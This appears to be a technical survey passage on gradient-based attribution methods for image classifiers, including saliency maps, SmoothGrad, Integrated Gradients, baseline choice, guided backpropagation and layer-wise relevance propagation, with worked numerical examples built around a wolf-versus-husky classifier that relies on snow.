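# Gradient-based methods for visualising the concepts that determine an image classifier's decision

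## How an image classifier reaches a decision, and what a picture of it can show

An image classifier is a program that scores how well a photograph fits each class on a fixed list, such as "wolf" or "husky". Since 2012, when a network called AlexNet won the ImageNet object-recognition contest by a wide margin, the leading classifiers have been deep neural networks. These networks learn their millions of internal numbers from labelled examples, so nobody has written down the rule they use to tell a wolf from a husky. Bau (2024), in *Salience Maps*, says this rule is hard to recover because the computation is long and its inputs are pixels, which mean very little one at a time. Researchers have therefore developed methods to picture what drove a trained network's decision. Many use the gradient, the list of rates at which a score would change if each pixel or internal value changed slightly.

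In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to separate wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. It therefore labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The label alone would suggest that the classifier had confused two similar animals. A picture with the snow highlighted points to a worse fault, which is that the classifier relied on the background instead of the animal.

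### From pixels to a class score

Fleuret's *Visualizing the processing in the input* lists the layers of VGG19, an older convolutional network whose layout is easy to follow. The network receives the husky photograph as 224 × 224 pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue, or 150,528 numbers in total. The first layer has 64 filters, each a block of learned weights covering 3 × 3 pixels. The network slides each filter over the image and, at every position, multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath, sums the products and adds a constant called the bias.

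A 3 × 3 filter with −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle, 1 down the right and no bias detects vertical edges where a black-and-white image changes from dark to light, from left to right. When the left column covers dark fur (brightness 0.2) and the right column covers snow (0.9), the filter outputs 3 × 0.9 − 3 × 0.2 = 2.1. On an even stretch of snow, it outputs 0.

A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: x = max(0, s). This filter gives −2.1 for an edge from light to dark, which the ReLU turns into 0. A unit's activation is its value for a given image. One filter's activations over all positions form a feature map, and the filter itself is called a channel.

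Every few layers, max pooling keeps only the largest activation in each 2 × 2 block and so halves the height and width of the maps. Filters in later layers take in all the feature maps of the layer before, which allows them to respond to textures and parts of objects as well as edges. At the end of the convolutional part VGG19 has 512 maps of 7 × 7 activations. Three linear layers, each a set of weighted sums over everything in the layer before, turn these 25,088 numbers into 1,000 class scores, or logits. The softmax function then converts the scores y into probabilities:

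p(class c) = exp(y_c) / sum of exp(y_k) over all classes k

If "wolf" scores 3, "husky" scores 1 and the other classes are negligible, "wolf" gets a probability of 0.88. Scores of 5 and 3 give the same probability. A class's probability can also rise only because another class's score has fallen, so many visualisation methods explain the class score instead.

The wolf classifier is a shortened version of this arrangement. Ribeiro and colleagues took the activations of the first max-pooling layer of Inception, a network Google had already trained, and fitted a logistic regression to them. The regression computes one weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a probability.

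Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write a whole network as a single formula,

f(x) = Wᵐ φ(Wᵐ⁻¹ φ(… φ(W¹x + b¹) …) + bᵐ⁻¹) + bᵐ

where Wⁱ and bⁱ are the weights and biases of layer i and φ is the ReLU. Convolution fits the formula, since it amounts to a matrix multiplication once the pixels are in the right order. Apart from the choice of maxima in pooling, φ is the only part that is not linear. For one particular image each ReLU is either open or shut, and as long as none of them switches, the network is just a linear function plus a constant.

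A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches instead of sliding filters across it. It turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token and adds an extra token, CLS, that belongs to no patch. In every layer, attention lets each token draw information from all the others, in proportions that depend on the image. The network then computes the class scores from the final CLS token. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* that this breaks the direct link between a unit and a place in the image, which nearly all methods for finding concepts in parts of an image rely on. Gradients can be computed for both transformers and convolutional networks.

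### A gradient by hand

Imagine a network with two inputs, the brightness of the ground x₁ and the brightness of the animal's coat x₂, and a single ReLU unit h that feeds the "wolf" score y:

s = 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5,  h = max(0, s),  y = 3h

For a husky on snow, with x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.4, the forward pass gives s = 0.9, h = 0.9 and y = 2.7. The backward pass starts at y and works back to the inputs, multiplying the rates of change along the way. The score y changes three times as fast as h. The gate is open because s is positive, so h changes exactly as fast as s and the rate stays at 3. s changes by 2 for each unit of x₁ and by −1 for each unit of x₂. Multiplying these rates by 3 gives the gradient, (6, −3). As a check, raising x₁ by 0.01 raises the score from 2.70 to 2.76.

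If the same animal is on dark ground, with x₁ = 0.3, then s = −0.3, the gate is shut, the score is 0 and the gradient is (0, 0). No small change to either input changes the score, but raising x₁ to 0.6 would open the gate and give a score of 0.9. A gradient describes only the effect of small changes to one image, so a zero in it does not prove that the ground is irrelevant.

In a real network, many paths lead from a pixel to a score. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) writes the derivative as a sum over these paths, where each path contributes the product of its weights and the slopes of the activation functions along it. Training uses the same procedure to determine how to adjust the weights, while a visualisation keeps the weights fixed and takes the gradient of the score with respect to the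 input. One backward pass gives all 150,528 derivatives, whereas covering up the image piece by piece requires a new forward pass for every position of the cover.

### Where, what, and what would change

Most pictures of a classifier's decision are attribution maps, which give every pixel or region a number for its role in a score, usually shown as a colour laid over the photograph. They show where the evidence lies. Pixel gradients, class activation maps and occlusion (covering a region and recording the drop in the score) all produce such maps. The results are sometimes odd. Fleuret moved a blank square of 32 × 32 pixels across a photograph of a penguin and found that the ice mattered a great deal to the score but the penguin did not.

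For the husky in the snow, a good attribution map highlights the ground. The classifier could be responding to the texture of snow, to whiteness, or to any bright area low in the frame, and all three would give the same map. Ribeiro and colleagues describe the trigger as "snow (or light background at the bottom)", which does not settle which it is. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem with birds. Its map for the Northern Flicker, a woodpecker, marks the head, with its black eye and red stripe, but cannot separate the effect of colour from that of shape. Maps for other species nearly always mark the head or upper body too. *CRAFT* (2022), a paper on extracting concepts from networks, attributes the limited practical value of heatmaps partly to this inability to show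 what the classifier responds to within a region.

To find out which property is at work, one has to interpret the network's internal units. For each channel, Achtibat and colleagues collected the images in which it had mattered most to a prediction, and concluded that the strongest evidence for the woodpecker was a dotted texture on its torso. Two other approaches have the same purpose: feature visualisation, which synthesises an image that activates a chosen unit, and methods that test a network for a property the user names.

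Counterfactual explanations show what would alter the decision. Wang and colleagues describe them as a search for minimal and meaningful changes to the input. For example, one might repaint the snow as grass and see whether "wolf" becomes "husky". The gradient alone is a poor guide to such changes, because the pixel changes that move a score fastest tend to look like faint noise. Recent methods therefore use a diffusion model, an image generator, to keep the altered photograph realistic.

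A heatmap does not show in advance whether removing a piece of evidence would change the prediction. Suppose that snow on the ground and snow on the trees are each enough for the classifier to predict "wolf". Removing the snow from the ground then leaves the prediction the same, although that snow was evidence. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) covers such cases with a complementary definition: a minimal set of concepts that guarantees the prediction as long as they stay unchanged. In this example, either patch of snow is such a set.

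### Sensitivity and contribution

Even a map that shows only where the important features are can measure either how sensitive the score is to each feature or how much each feature contributes to it. For example, if the wolf score is 3a + b, where a is the amount of snow and b is the amount of grey fur, a photograph with a = 0 and b = 2 scores 2. The gradient is (3, 1), so adding a little snow would raise the score three times as much as adding the same amount of fur. A ranking by sensitivity therefore puts snow first, even though the photograph has none. Multiplying each coefficient by the value of its feature gives a contribution of 3 × 0 = 0 for snow and 1 × 2 = 2 for fur, so fur accounts for the entire score.

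Sensitivity and contribution are both valid ways to explain a classifier's decision, but they answer different questions. For a car detector, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, describe sensitivity as answering "what makes this image more/less a car?" and contribution as answering "what makes this image a car?" Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with two investments of x₁ and x₂ dollars that produce a final capital of 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. An extra dollar would return more in the second investment, but if someone put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, $105,000 of the final $115,000 comes from the first. Ancona and colleagues call sensitivities "local" attributions and contributions "global" ones. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) uses these terms the other way round, so readers need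 the formula to tell which is meant.

Measuring a contribution requires a baseline, a reference input to compare against. The sums above implicitly used zero. If the baseline is instead a wolf photograph with a = 1 and b = 2, the missing snow contributes −3 and the fur contributes nothing. Biases can also keep the contributions from adding up to the score. In the two-input network, gradient times input gives 5.4 for the snowy ground and −1.2 for the coat, a total of 4.2. The score was 2.7, and the −1.5 difference comes from the bias, which belongs to neither input.

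### Encoded and used

In this literature, snow and grey fur are examples of concepts, a term with no single definition. Lee and colleagues take a concept to be any notion that natural language can describe, such as "ear", "fluffy" or "fluffy ear". Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, define a concept by example: "striped" is whatever distinguishes photographs of striped things from random photographs. They then look for a direction among the activations that separates the two groups. Another definition, which Lee and colleagues quote, requires a concept to be important for the model's decisions. This definition combines encoding and use, which are worth keeping separate because a network can encode a property, in the sense that its activations reveal it, without using it to decide.

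In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found a case much like the husky's. They trained a network on composite pictures in which waterbirds always appeared over water and landbirds over land. It scored 38.4% on the worst combination of bird and background. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on plain backgrounds. The first network had therefore encoded the birds well but still relied on the backgrounds. Retraining only its last layer, on a small set of pictures without the correlation, greatly improved the worst result. Its earlier training on ImageNet might explain how well it encoded the birds, but the researchers saw a similar gap in networks trained from scratch on simpler composites.

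A network can also encode information without using it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count black shapes, then copied activations from one image's run into another's. In the final layers, a simple classifier could read the count from the shapes' tokens with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing those tokens' activations had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the count was hard to read from the same tokens, but replacing their activations could change the answer. The experiment used one small model and artificial images, but it is enough to show that encoding is not proof of use. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend removing or changing the information and checking whether later computation changes as expected, which for the wolf classifier means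 removing the snow.

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible to the degree that people find it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that the two must be kept separate. In the husky example, a heatmap centred on the animal's muzzle would look sensible to almost anyone, but it would be false for this classifier and would hide its fault. They add that people's judgements of an explanation can measure only its plausibility, because people who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation.

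People can be confident in their reading of an explanation and still be wrong. Achtibat and colleagues trained two classifiers, one of which relied on a black border around the image, and asked people to judge from the explanations whether the border had influenced a prediction. Participants who saw maps from Integrated Gradients, a widely used attribution method, performed at about chance level. They correctly identified 53.7% of the cases where the border had influenced the prediction and 49.7% of the cases where it had not. They also reported the highest confidence of any group, about 77%.

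The wolf experiment had a better result. Of 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning, 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue before seeing any explanations, and 25 did so afterwards. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. Here the explanation was right, and Ribeiro and colleagues could know that because they had built the fault into the classifier. The students' agreement is weaker evidence, since nearly half of them had already mentioned snow before seeing the explanations.

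With an ordinary network, nobody knows the correct explanation in advance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on text models, describes validating faithfulness as an open problem: researchers measure faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary between tasks or models. Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to be faithful everywhere, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They prefer to ask whether a method is faithful enough to be useful for a particular model, task or group of similar inputs.

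## Gradients of the class score with respect to the pixels

The simplest attribution map is an image of the gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels, computed in one backward pass. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied this idea to a network trained on ImageNet. Researchers still use their map as a baseline, and most of the methods below began as attempts to fix its flaws.

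### From the gradient to a picture

Simonyan and colleagues start from a model that is easy to read, in which the class score is a weighted sum of the pixels of an image I:

S(I) = w · I + b

Here the size of a weight shows how strongly its pixel affects the score. A deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel, but close to one particular photograph I₀ a linear function approximates its score:

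S(I) ≈ S(I₀) + w · (I − I₀), where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

The gradient takes the place of the weights, for this photograph only.

To make the map, one runs the photograph forward through the network, picks a class (usually the one with the highest score) and runs a backward pass from its score. Each pixel then has three derivatives, for red, green and blue. Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest absolute value of the three, so a pixel with derivatives of 0.2, −0.7 and 0.4 gets 0.7. Fleuret adds the three derivatives with their signs in his plain gradient maps, which gives −0.1 for this pixel. Another convention is to add their absolute values, which gives 1.3. The same pixel can therefore look important in one map and negligible in another, even though the network is the same.

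Taking the absolute value of each derivative hides whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the score. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) nevertheless found in *SmoothGrad* that absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet. They suggest this is because a dark ball on a bright background and a white ball on a dark one produce derivatives of opposite sign, although both are balls. They also cap the values at about the 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black.

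Simonyan and colleagues tested whether the map could locate objects. Because the map might mark only an object's most distinctive part, they passed its strongest and weakest pixels to a colour-based segmentation program and drew a box around the result. They entered this method in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, where its error with five guesses per image was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. That is respectable for a network trained without information about where objects are, though the segmentation program contributed to the result.

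### Why the maps look noisy

A raw gradient map usually shows scattered bright specks that are only roughly concentrated on the object. The specks might accurately reflect a network that relies on scattered pixels, or they might be local fluctuations in the gradient that have little bearing on the decision.

Smilkov and colleagues looked for such fluctuations by moving gradually from a photograph to a slightly altered copy that looked identical to a person. The network classified every image along the way correctly, yet the derivatives for a single pixel changed sharply. The function S(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) shows how this can happen. It stays within 0.01 of the line S = x, but its derivative, 1 + 10 cos(1000x), swings between −9 and 11. ReLU networks have similar ripples, but with corners instead of smooth curves, because the slope jumps whenever a gate opens or shuts.

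In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) tested the role of the gates directly by training networks that differed only in the smoothness of the activation function. They measured the average spatial frequency of the gradient maps, which is higher for grainier maps. On Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, it was 0.390 in their units with ordinary ReLUs and 0.202 with a smooth substitute. At least some of the grain therefore comes from the function the network computes, not from errors in calculating the gradient. Some bright specks may still mark nothing that the decision depends on. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) treats as uncertain whether the noise encodes real features of the model.

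### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad, the method of Smilkov and colleagues, averages the gradient over noisy copies of the photograph:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × sum over k = 1 … n of ∂S/∂x at (x + εₖ), where εₖ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

They found that a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values gave the best balance between a clean map and a sharp one. For pixels from 0 to 255, 10% means a standard deviation of 25.5. They saw little further change beyond 50 copies. They chose these settings by eye because they had no correct map to compare with, and the best noise level varied from image to image. The settings have hardly changed since then. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* uses 5% to 20% noise and about 50 copies.

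For the rippled function above, noise with σ = 0.005 brings the average derivative to within 0.0001 of 1. Averaging keeps the slope that persists across the neighbourhood and cancels the ripples, even though they are part of the function. With enough copies, SmoothGrad gives the gradient of a blurred score, the average of S(x + ε) over the noise, whereas the network classified the photograph using S itself. If a classifier does depend on a very fine texture, SmoothGrad can hide that dependence.

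The effect of averaging depends on the network. Mehrpanah and colleagues compared the graininess of each explanation with that of the raw gradient. On Imagenette, SmoothGrad lowered graininess by 0.104 for their ReLU network but by only 0.005 for their network with smooth activations. On ImageNet, the difference was 0.017 for ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, and 0.001 for a vision transformer. The difference in graininess is a rough proxy for faithfulness, because two equally grainy maps can highlight different places.

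The noise can also push pixel values outside the valid range, such as below black. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the remaining grain in SmoothGrad maps to these invalid samples and puts their share at up to about 12.6%.

### Saturation, and gradient times input

Noise is not the only trouble with a gradient. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with a single input and a single ReLU:

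f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is 0 because the function is flat there, even though x, the only input, accounts for the whole rise in output from 0 to 1. This is called saturation. The feature has already had its full effect, so slightly more or less of it doesn't change the output. In a photograph full of snow, the "wolf" score could be equally flat with respect to snow.

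SmoothGrad does not help here because, with σ = 0.2, a noisy copy would have to fall five standard deviations below 2 to reach the sloping part of the function.

Gradient times input, which the previous section used to measure contributions, multiplies each derivative by the value of its pixel:

GIᵢ(x) = xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ

In the saturated example the product is 2 × 0 = 0, so the fault remains. Multiplying makes maps look sharper, but Smilkov and colleagues warn that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph. An edge between black and white in the image can produce an edge in the map even if the gradient has none. If black has the value 0, the pixels of a black ball on a white background are always 0 in the map, however much the classifier relies on them.

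### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' solution was to collect gradients all the way from a baseline x′ to the image x. Their method, Integrated Gradients, follows the straight line x′ + α(x − x′), where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. By the chain rule, the score changes along this line at the rate

df/dα = sum over i of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives f(x) − f(x′), the whole change in score. The right side is a sum with one term per pixel, and each pixel's attribution is its own term:

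IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the saturated example with baseline 0, the line is x = 2α. The output's slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the integral is 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the entire output.

The derivation also proves that the attributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′), which is called completeness. In the previous section, the "wolf" network y = 3 max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5) had a score of 2.7 for ground brightness x₁ = 0.9 and coat brightness x₂ = 0.4, but the gradient times input contributions summed to 4.2. On the line from (0, 0) to this input, the gradient is zero for the first 36% of the way and (6, −3) for the remaining 64%. Integrated Gradients therefore attributes about 3.47 to the ground and −0.77 to the coat, which add up to 2.7.

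In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over equally spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually came within 5% of the true value. They advise checking that the attributions add up to approximately the difference between the class scores of the image and the baseline.

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. Suppose the score is the smaller of two inputs, min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives x₁ the full score of 1 because x₁ is the smaller value along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Another rule raises the inputs one at a time and averages over both orders, giving each input one half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

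They still argued that Integrated Gradients was the only method of its kind to meet a short list of requirements, including that two networks computing the same function must get the same map. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and supply four corrected sets of axioms. The axioms govern how to divide a difference in score once someone has chosen a baseline, but not which baseline to use. Later proofs also limit what a person can infer from a map on the basis of completeness.

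### The choice of baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues used a black image because it shows no object and gets a score near zero. But the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero wherever the photograph is also black, so the black ball again receives no credit. With a white baseline, the ball would receive credit but the white background would not.

Changing the baseline can even reverse the sign of an attribution. If the baseline for the "wolf" network is white, (1, 1), instead of black, the baseline score is 1.5 and the gate stays open all the way to (0.9, 0.4). The ground now gets (0.9 − 1) × 6 = −0.6 and the coat gets (0.4 − 1) × (−3) = 1.8. These add up to 1.2, the correct difference between 2.7 and 1.5. The bright ground explained the whole score with the black baseline, but now it counts slightly against "wolf" because it is a little darker than the white baseline. Both maps are complete, but someone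 who saw only the second would not see that the snow raises the "wolf" score.

No baseline colour is neutral. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that people see a black or grey patch as hiding something, whereas a network processes it like any other input, so what counts as empty depends on the model and its training data. One response is to average the maps from many baselines. Kavak and Wachinger (2026) do this in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, drawing each baseline as random noise so that hardly any pixel matches it exactly.

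Several recent methods use image generators to replace the straight line between baseline and image with a curved path through more realistic images, and their papers report large gains over a black baseline. Kavak and Wachinger point out that these methods change the baseline as well as the path. Changing the baseline changes the total that the map explains, whereas changing only the path redistributes that total among the pixels. When they straightened the curved paths but kept the endpoints, the maps were as good or better. Shuffling the generated baselines between photographs improved the results of a test that deletes the highest-ranked pixels. Averaging maps over plain noise baselines, with straight paths, came first among 15 methods on seven of nine measures and second on the other two. The experiments covered three datasets and two classifiers, and are a good reason to try several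 baselines before any method that needs more computation.

The choice of path may still affect how noisy the map is. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, observe that the straight-line path adds outlines and fine texture at the same rate, and that the texture can cause erratic gradients early in the path. Their path adds large structures first. They report cleaner maps, but note that their mathematical argument for the path does not establish that its maps are more faithful.

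### How the older methods compare today

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) compared Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and several newer methods on six ImageNet classifiers, three convolutional networks and three transformers. One test, insertion, reveals pixels in order of their attribution and measures how quickly the classifier's confidence rises. Integrated Gradients beat SmoothGrad on this test for all six models, scoring 0.395 against 0.183 on the convolutional network ResNet101. Another test measures how much the map overlaps with the outline of the object. SmoothGrad did better on this one for all six models, scoring 0.129 against 0.078 on ResNet101. The outline test favours maps that match what people expect, so a faithful map of a classifier that relies on background snow would score badly.

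The new method in that paper squares the gradients along the path and converts them into weights that stay nearly equal unless some pixels stand out. Its insertion scores were about the same as those of the best competing method. Its clearest advantage was stability, meaning how little the map changes when the photograph changes slightly. On ResNet101, the largest change was over 100 times smaller than for the next-best method. Part of this advantage comes from the small numbers in its maps, and on a measure that accounts for their size, the advantage was about twelvefold. A map that never changed would also be perfectly stable, and Myana and colleagues themselves say that stability does not guarantee faithfulness.

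### Gradients averaged over the training set

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP as Explanation*, uses the training images to decide which parts of a gradient to trust. The starting point is the average gradient outer product, or AGOP. If g is the gradient of the predicted class's score for one training image, the outer product g gᵀ is a table of the products of every pair of its entries, and the AGOP is the average of these tables over the training set. Katakam keeps only the diagonal, which holds the average squared derivative for each pixel:

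dⱼ = average over training images of gⱼ²

AGOP-Global uses d itself as the map, so it is the same for every photograph and describes the model, not a single decision. AGOP-Weighted multiplies the present photograph's gradient by a factor based on d:

|gⱼ| × √(dⱼ / largest d)

Suppose the gradients at two pixels are (3, 0) on one training image and (−1, 1) on another. Their average squares are 5 and 0.5, so the factors are 1 and 0.32. If a new photograph has the gradient (1, 2), the weighted map is (1, 0.63). The second pixel has the larger derivative, but the first ranks higher after weighting because the network was more sensitive to it during training.

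Katakam tested the maps on greyscale images of 8 × 8 pixels in which a four-pixel shape determined the class, so the relevant pixels were known. The shape was brighter than its surroundings in the "linear" task, scaled the random background in the "multiplicative" task, and varied in position and rotation in the "moving" task. Katakam also tested the maps on CLEVR-XAI, which contains rendered scenes of metal and rubber objects, with a larger network, ResNet-18. The numbers below are the overlap between each map and the marked pixels, so higher is better.

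| Method | Linear | Multiplicative | Moving | CLEVR-XAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random map | 0.059 | 0.060 | 0.061 | 0.130 |
| Plain gradient | 0.201 | 0.090 | 0.225 | 0.124 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.218 | 0.048 | 0.540 | 0.109 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.181 | 0.165 | 0.242 | 0.179 |
| AGOP-Weighted | 0.314 | 0.204 | 0.233 | 0.129 |
| AGOP-Global | 0.235 | 0.337 | 0.080 | 0.149 |

No method is best on every task. AGOP-Global does well when the shape stays in one place and poorly when it moves, as expected, since its map never changes. Integrated Gradients does far better than the other methods on the moving shapes but worse than a random map on the multiplicative task. Every method fails on a fourth task, where the class depends on an exclusive-or of pixel values.

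On CLEVR-XAI, Katakam reports that AGOP-Weighted exceeds Integrated Gradients by 18%, but a random map does slightly better than either. Deleting or inserting pixels in the order given by the maps had almost the same effect as doing so at random. The idea is promising where the evidence stays in a fixed position, as it might in aligned medical scans, but the experiments do not show that it works on ordinary photographs with large networks.

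### Gradients in the wavelet domain

Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2025), in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, change what the gradient refers to. A wavelet transform rewrites an image as a set of coefficients, each of which describes a pattern of a certain size at a certain place: coarse ones for broad shapes, fine ones for texture and sharp edges. The transform is reversible, so one can compute the image x from its coefficients z and continue the backward pass one step further:

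∂S/∂z = ∂S/∂x × ∂x/∂z

For two neighbouring pixels, the simplest wavelet transform has one coefficient for their sum, (x₁ + x₂)/√2, and one for their difference, (x₁ − x₂)/√2. If the pixel gradient is (3, 3), the derivatives for the sum and the difference are 4.24 and 0, so the score responds to the pair's overall brightness. If the gradient is (3, −3), the derivatives are 0 and 4.24, so the score responds to the contrast between the two pixels. The usual map of absolute pixel gradients would show 3 and 3 in both cases. The wavelet derivatives are the same gradient in other coordinates, so they add no information about the network, but their absolute values still distinguish the two cases.

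Kasmi and colleagues also apply SmoothGrad's averaging and Integrated Gradients' path to the wavelet coefficients. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and one EfficientNet classifier, the wavelet form of Integrated Gradients scored 0.447 for insertion (higher is better) and 0.049 for deletion (lower is better). Ordinary Integrated Gradients scored 0.113 on both. The plain gradient scored 0.148 for insertion, better than SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, and 0.140 for deletion, worse than both. The maps also showed that a normally trained network relied more on fine scales than networks trained to resist adversarial changes, which agrees with earlier research on robustness.

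The result brings the explanation a little closer to identifying a feature. For the husky in the snow, it could help separate the grain of the snow from its broad white area. But wavelets are fixed patterns chosen by mathematicians, and they may not match the features the network learned.

### What a pixel gradient leaves out

Where the derivative exists, a pixel gradient exactly describes how the class score responds to infinitesimal changes to the image. In a ReLU network, it also predicts the effect of larger changes exactly until the first gate switches. After that, the prediction can be wrong. In the "wolf" network, the gradient at the snowy photograph predicts a score of −0.9 for dark ground with a brightness of 0.3, but the true score is 0. Replacing snow with grass changes thousands of pixels by large amounts, so a prediction from the gradient at the original photograph can be badly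 wrong.

The derivative of the score with respect to a pixel also sums the pixel's effects along every path through the network, so opposing effects can cancel. Suppose brightening one pixel of snow raises the "wolf" score by 2 through a texture filter and lowers it by 2 through a brightness filter. The pixel's derivative is 0, although the classifier uses the pixel in two ways. Separating the two effects requires derivatives with respect to the filters' activations instead of the pixels.

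## Methods that change the rules of the backward pass

SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients compute true gradients and then average them. Other methods change the backward pass, in which each layer passes the signal from the class score to the layer below by a fixed rule. They replace that rule but leave the forward pass alone, so the predictions stay the same. The resulting map usually looks cleaner than a gradient, but it no longer gives the rate at which the score changes with the input. Each new rule therefore needs its own argument that the map reflects the decision.

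### Three rules at a ReLU

A ReLU unit receives a number s in the forward pass and a signal R from the layer above in the backward pass. For the true gradient, R is the rate at which the class score changes with the unit's output, so a small increase in the output raises the score if R is positive and lowers it if R is negative. The methods differ in when the unit passes on R and when it passes on 0.

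| Method | Passes R on if | s = 2, R = 3 | s = 2, R = −3 | s = −2, R = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True gradient | s > 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Deconvolutional network | R > 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Guided backpropagation | s > 0 and R > 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Zeiler and Fergus introduced the deconvolutional network, or DeconvNet, in 2014. The same year, Springenberg and colleagues combined its backward-pass rule with the gradient's to create guided backpropagation. If a unit detects blue eyes and lowers the "wolf" score, the gradient includes the unit's negative signal, while DeconvNet and guided backpropagation drop it.

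### Recovering the photograph

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, compared plain gradients, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation on VGG16 with a photograph of a tabby cat. The gradient map was noisy but changed greatly when they explained a different class. The DeconvNet and guided backpropagation maps were much clearer but hardly changed. They concluded that these two methods partly reconstruct the input image, whatever the class.

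The proof concerns an untrained convolutional network with random weights. If the network has enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the photograph for every class. A small example shows why. A patch of two pixels has values (1, 0), and four filters have weights (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each filter has two copies, one with weight +1 in the class score and one with weight −1. Only the first two filters respond to the patch.

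In the true gradient, the two copies of each active filter cancel, leaving (0, 0). Guided backpropagation drops the copies with weight −1 and adds up the rest: (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), which is the patch at double strength. The result would be the same for a class with all the +1 and −1 weights swapped. In a network with random weights, the cancellation is not exact, so the true gradient looks like noise. But the filters that respond to a patch point, on average, in the direction of the patch, so adding them up recovers it.

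DeconvNet does not check whether a filter responded, so in the example it adds all four filters and gets (0, 0). Nie and colleagues proved that it produces noise in a random network without pooling. Max pooling sends the backward signal only to the most active unit in each block. This is close to the missing check, so with max pooling DeconvNet also recovers the image, though with texture-like artefacts.

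Small convolutional filters also help, because the number of filters needed for an accurate recovery grows with filter size. For 3 × 3 filters over three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that on the order of 1,000 filters are enough to keep the error below 0.1.

The proof assumes random weights, so it does not carry over directly to trained networks. Trained filters may cover only some of the possible patterns, and image patches that activate none of them are missing from the map. This is consistent with the partial image recovery on VGG16. A sharp muzzle in a guided backpropagation map of the husky may therefore show only that the photograph contains a muzzle.

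### Dividing the score among the inputs

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts with the class score itself and divides it among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share again, and so on down to the pixels. These shares are called relevance. If unit j has relevance Rⱼ, the basic rule gives its input i

Rⱼ × aᵢwᵢⱼ / (sum over k of aₖwₖⱼ)

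where aᵢ is the input's activation and wᵢⱼ is the weight that connects it to the unit. Suppose a "wolf" unit receives a contribution of 3 from snow texture, 1 from grey fur and −1 from blue eyes. With no bias, its output is 3. If its relevance is also 3, the rule returns the contributions unchanged: 3, 1 and −1.

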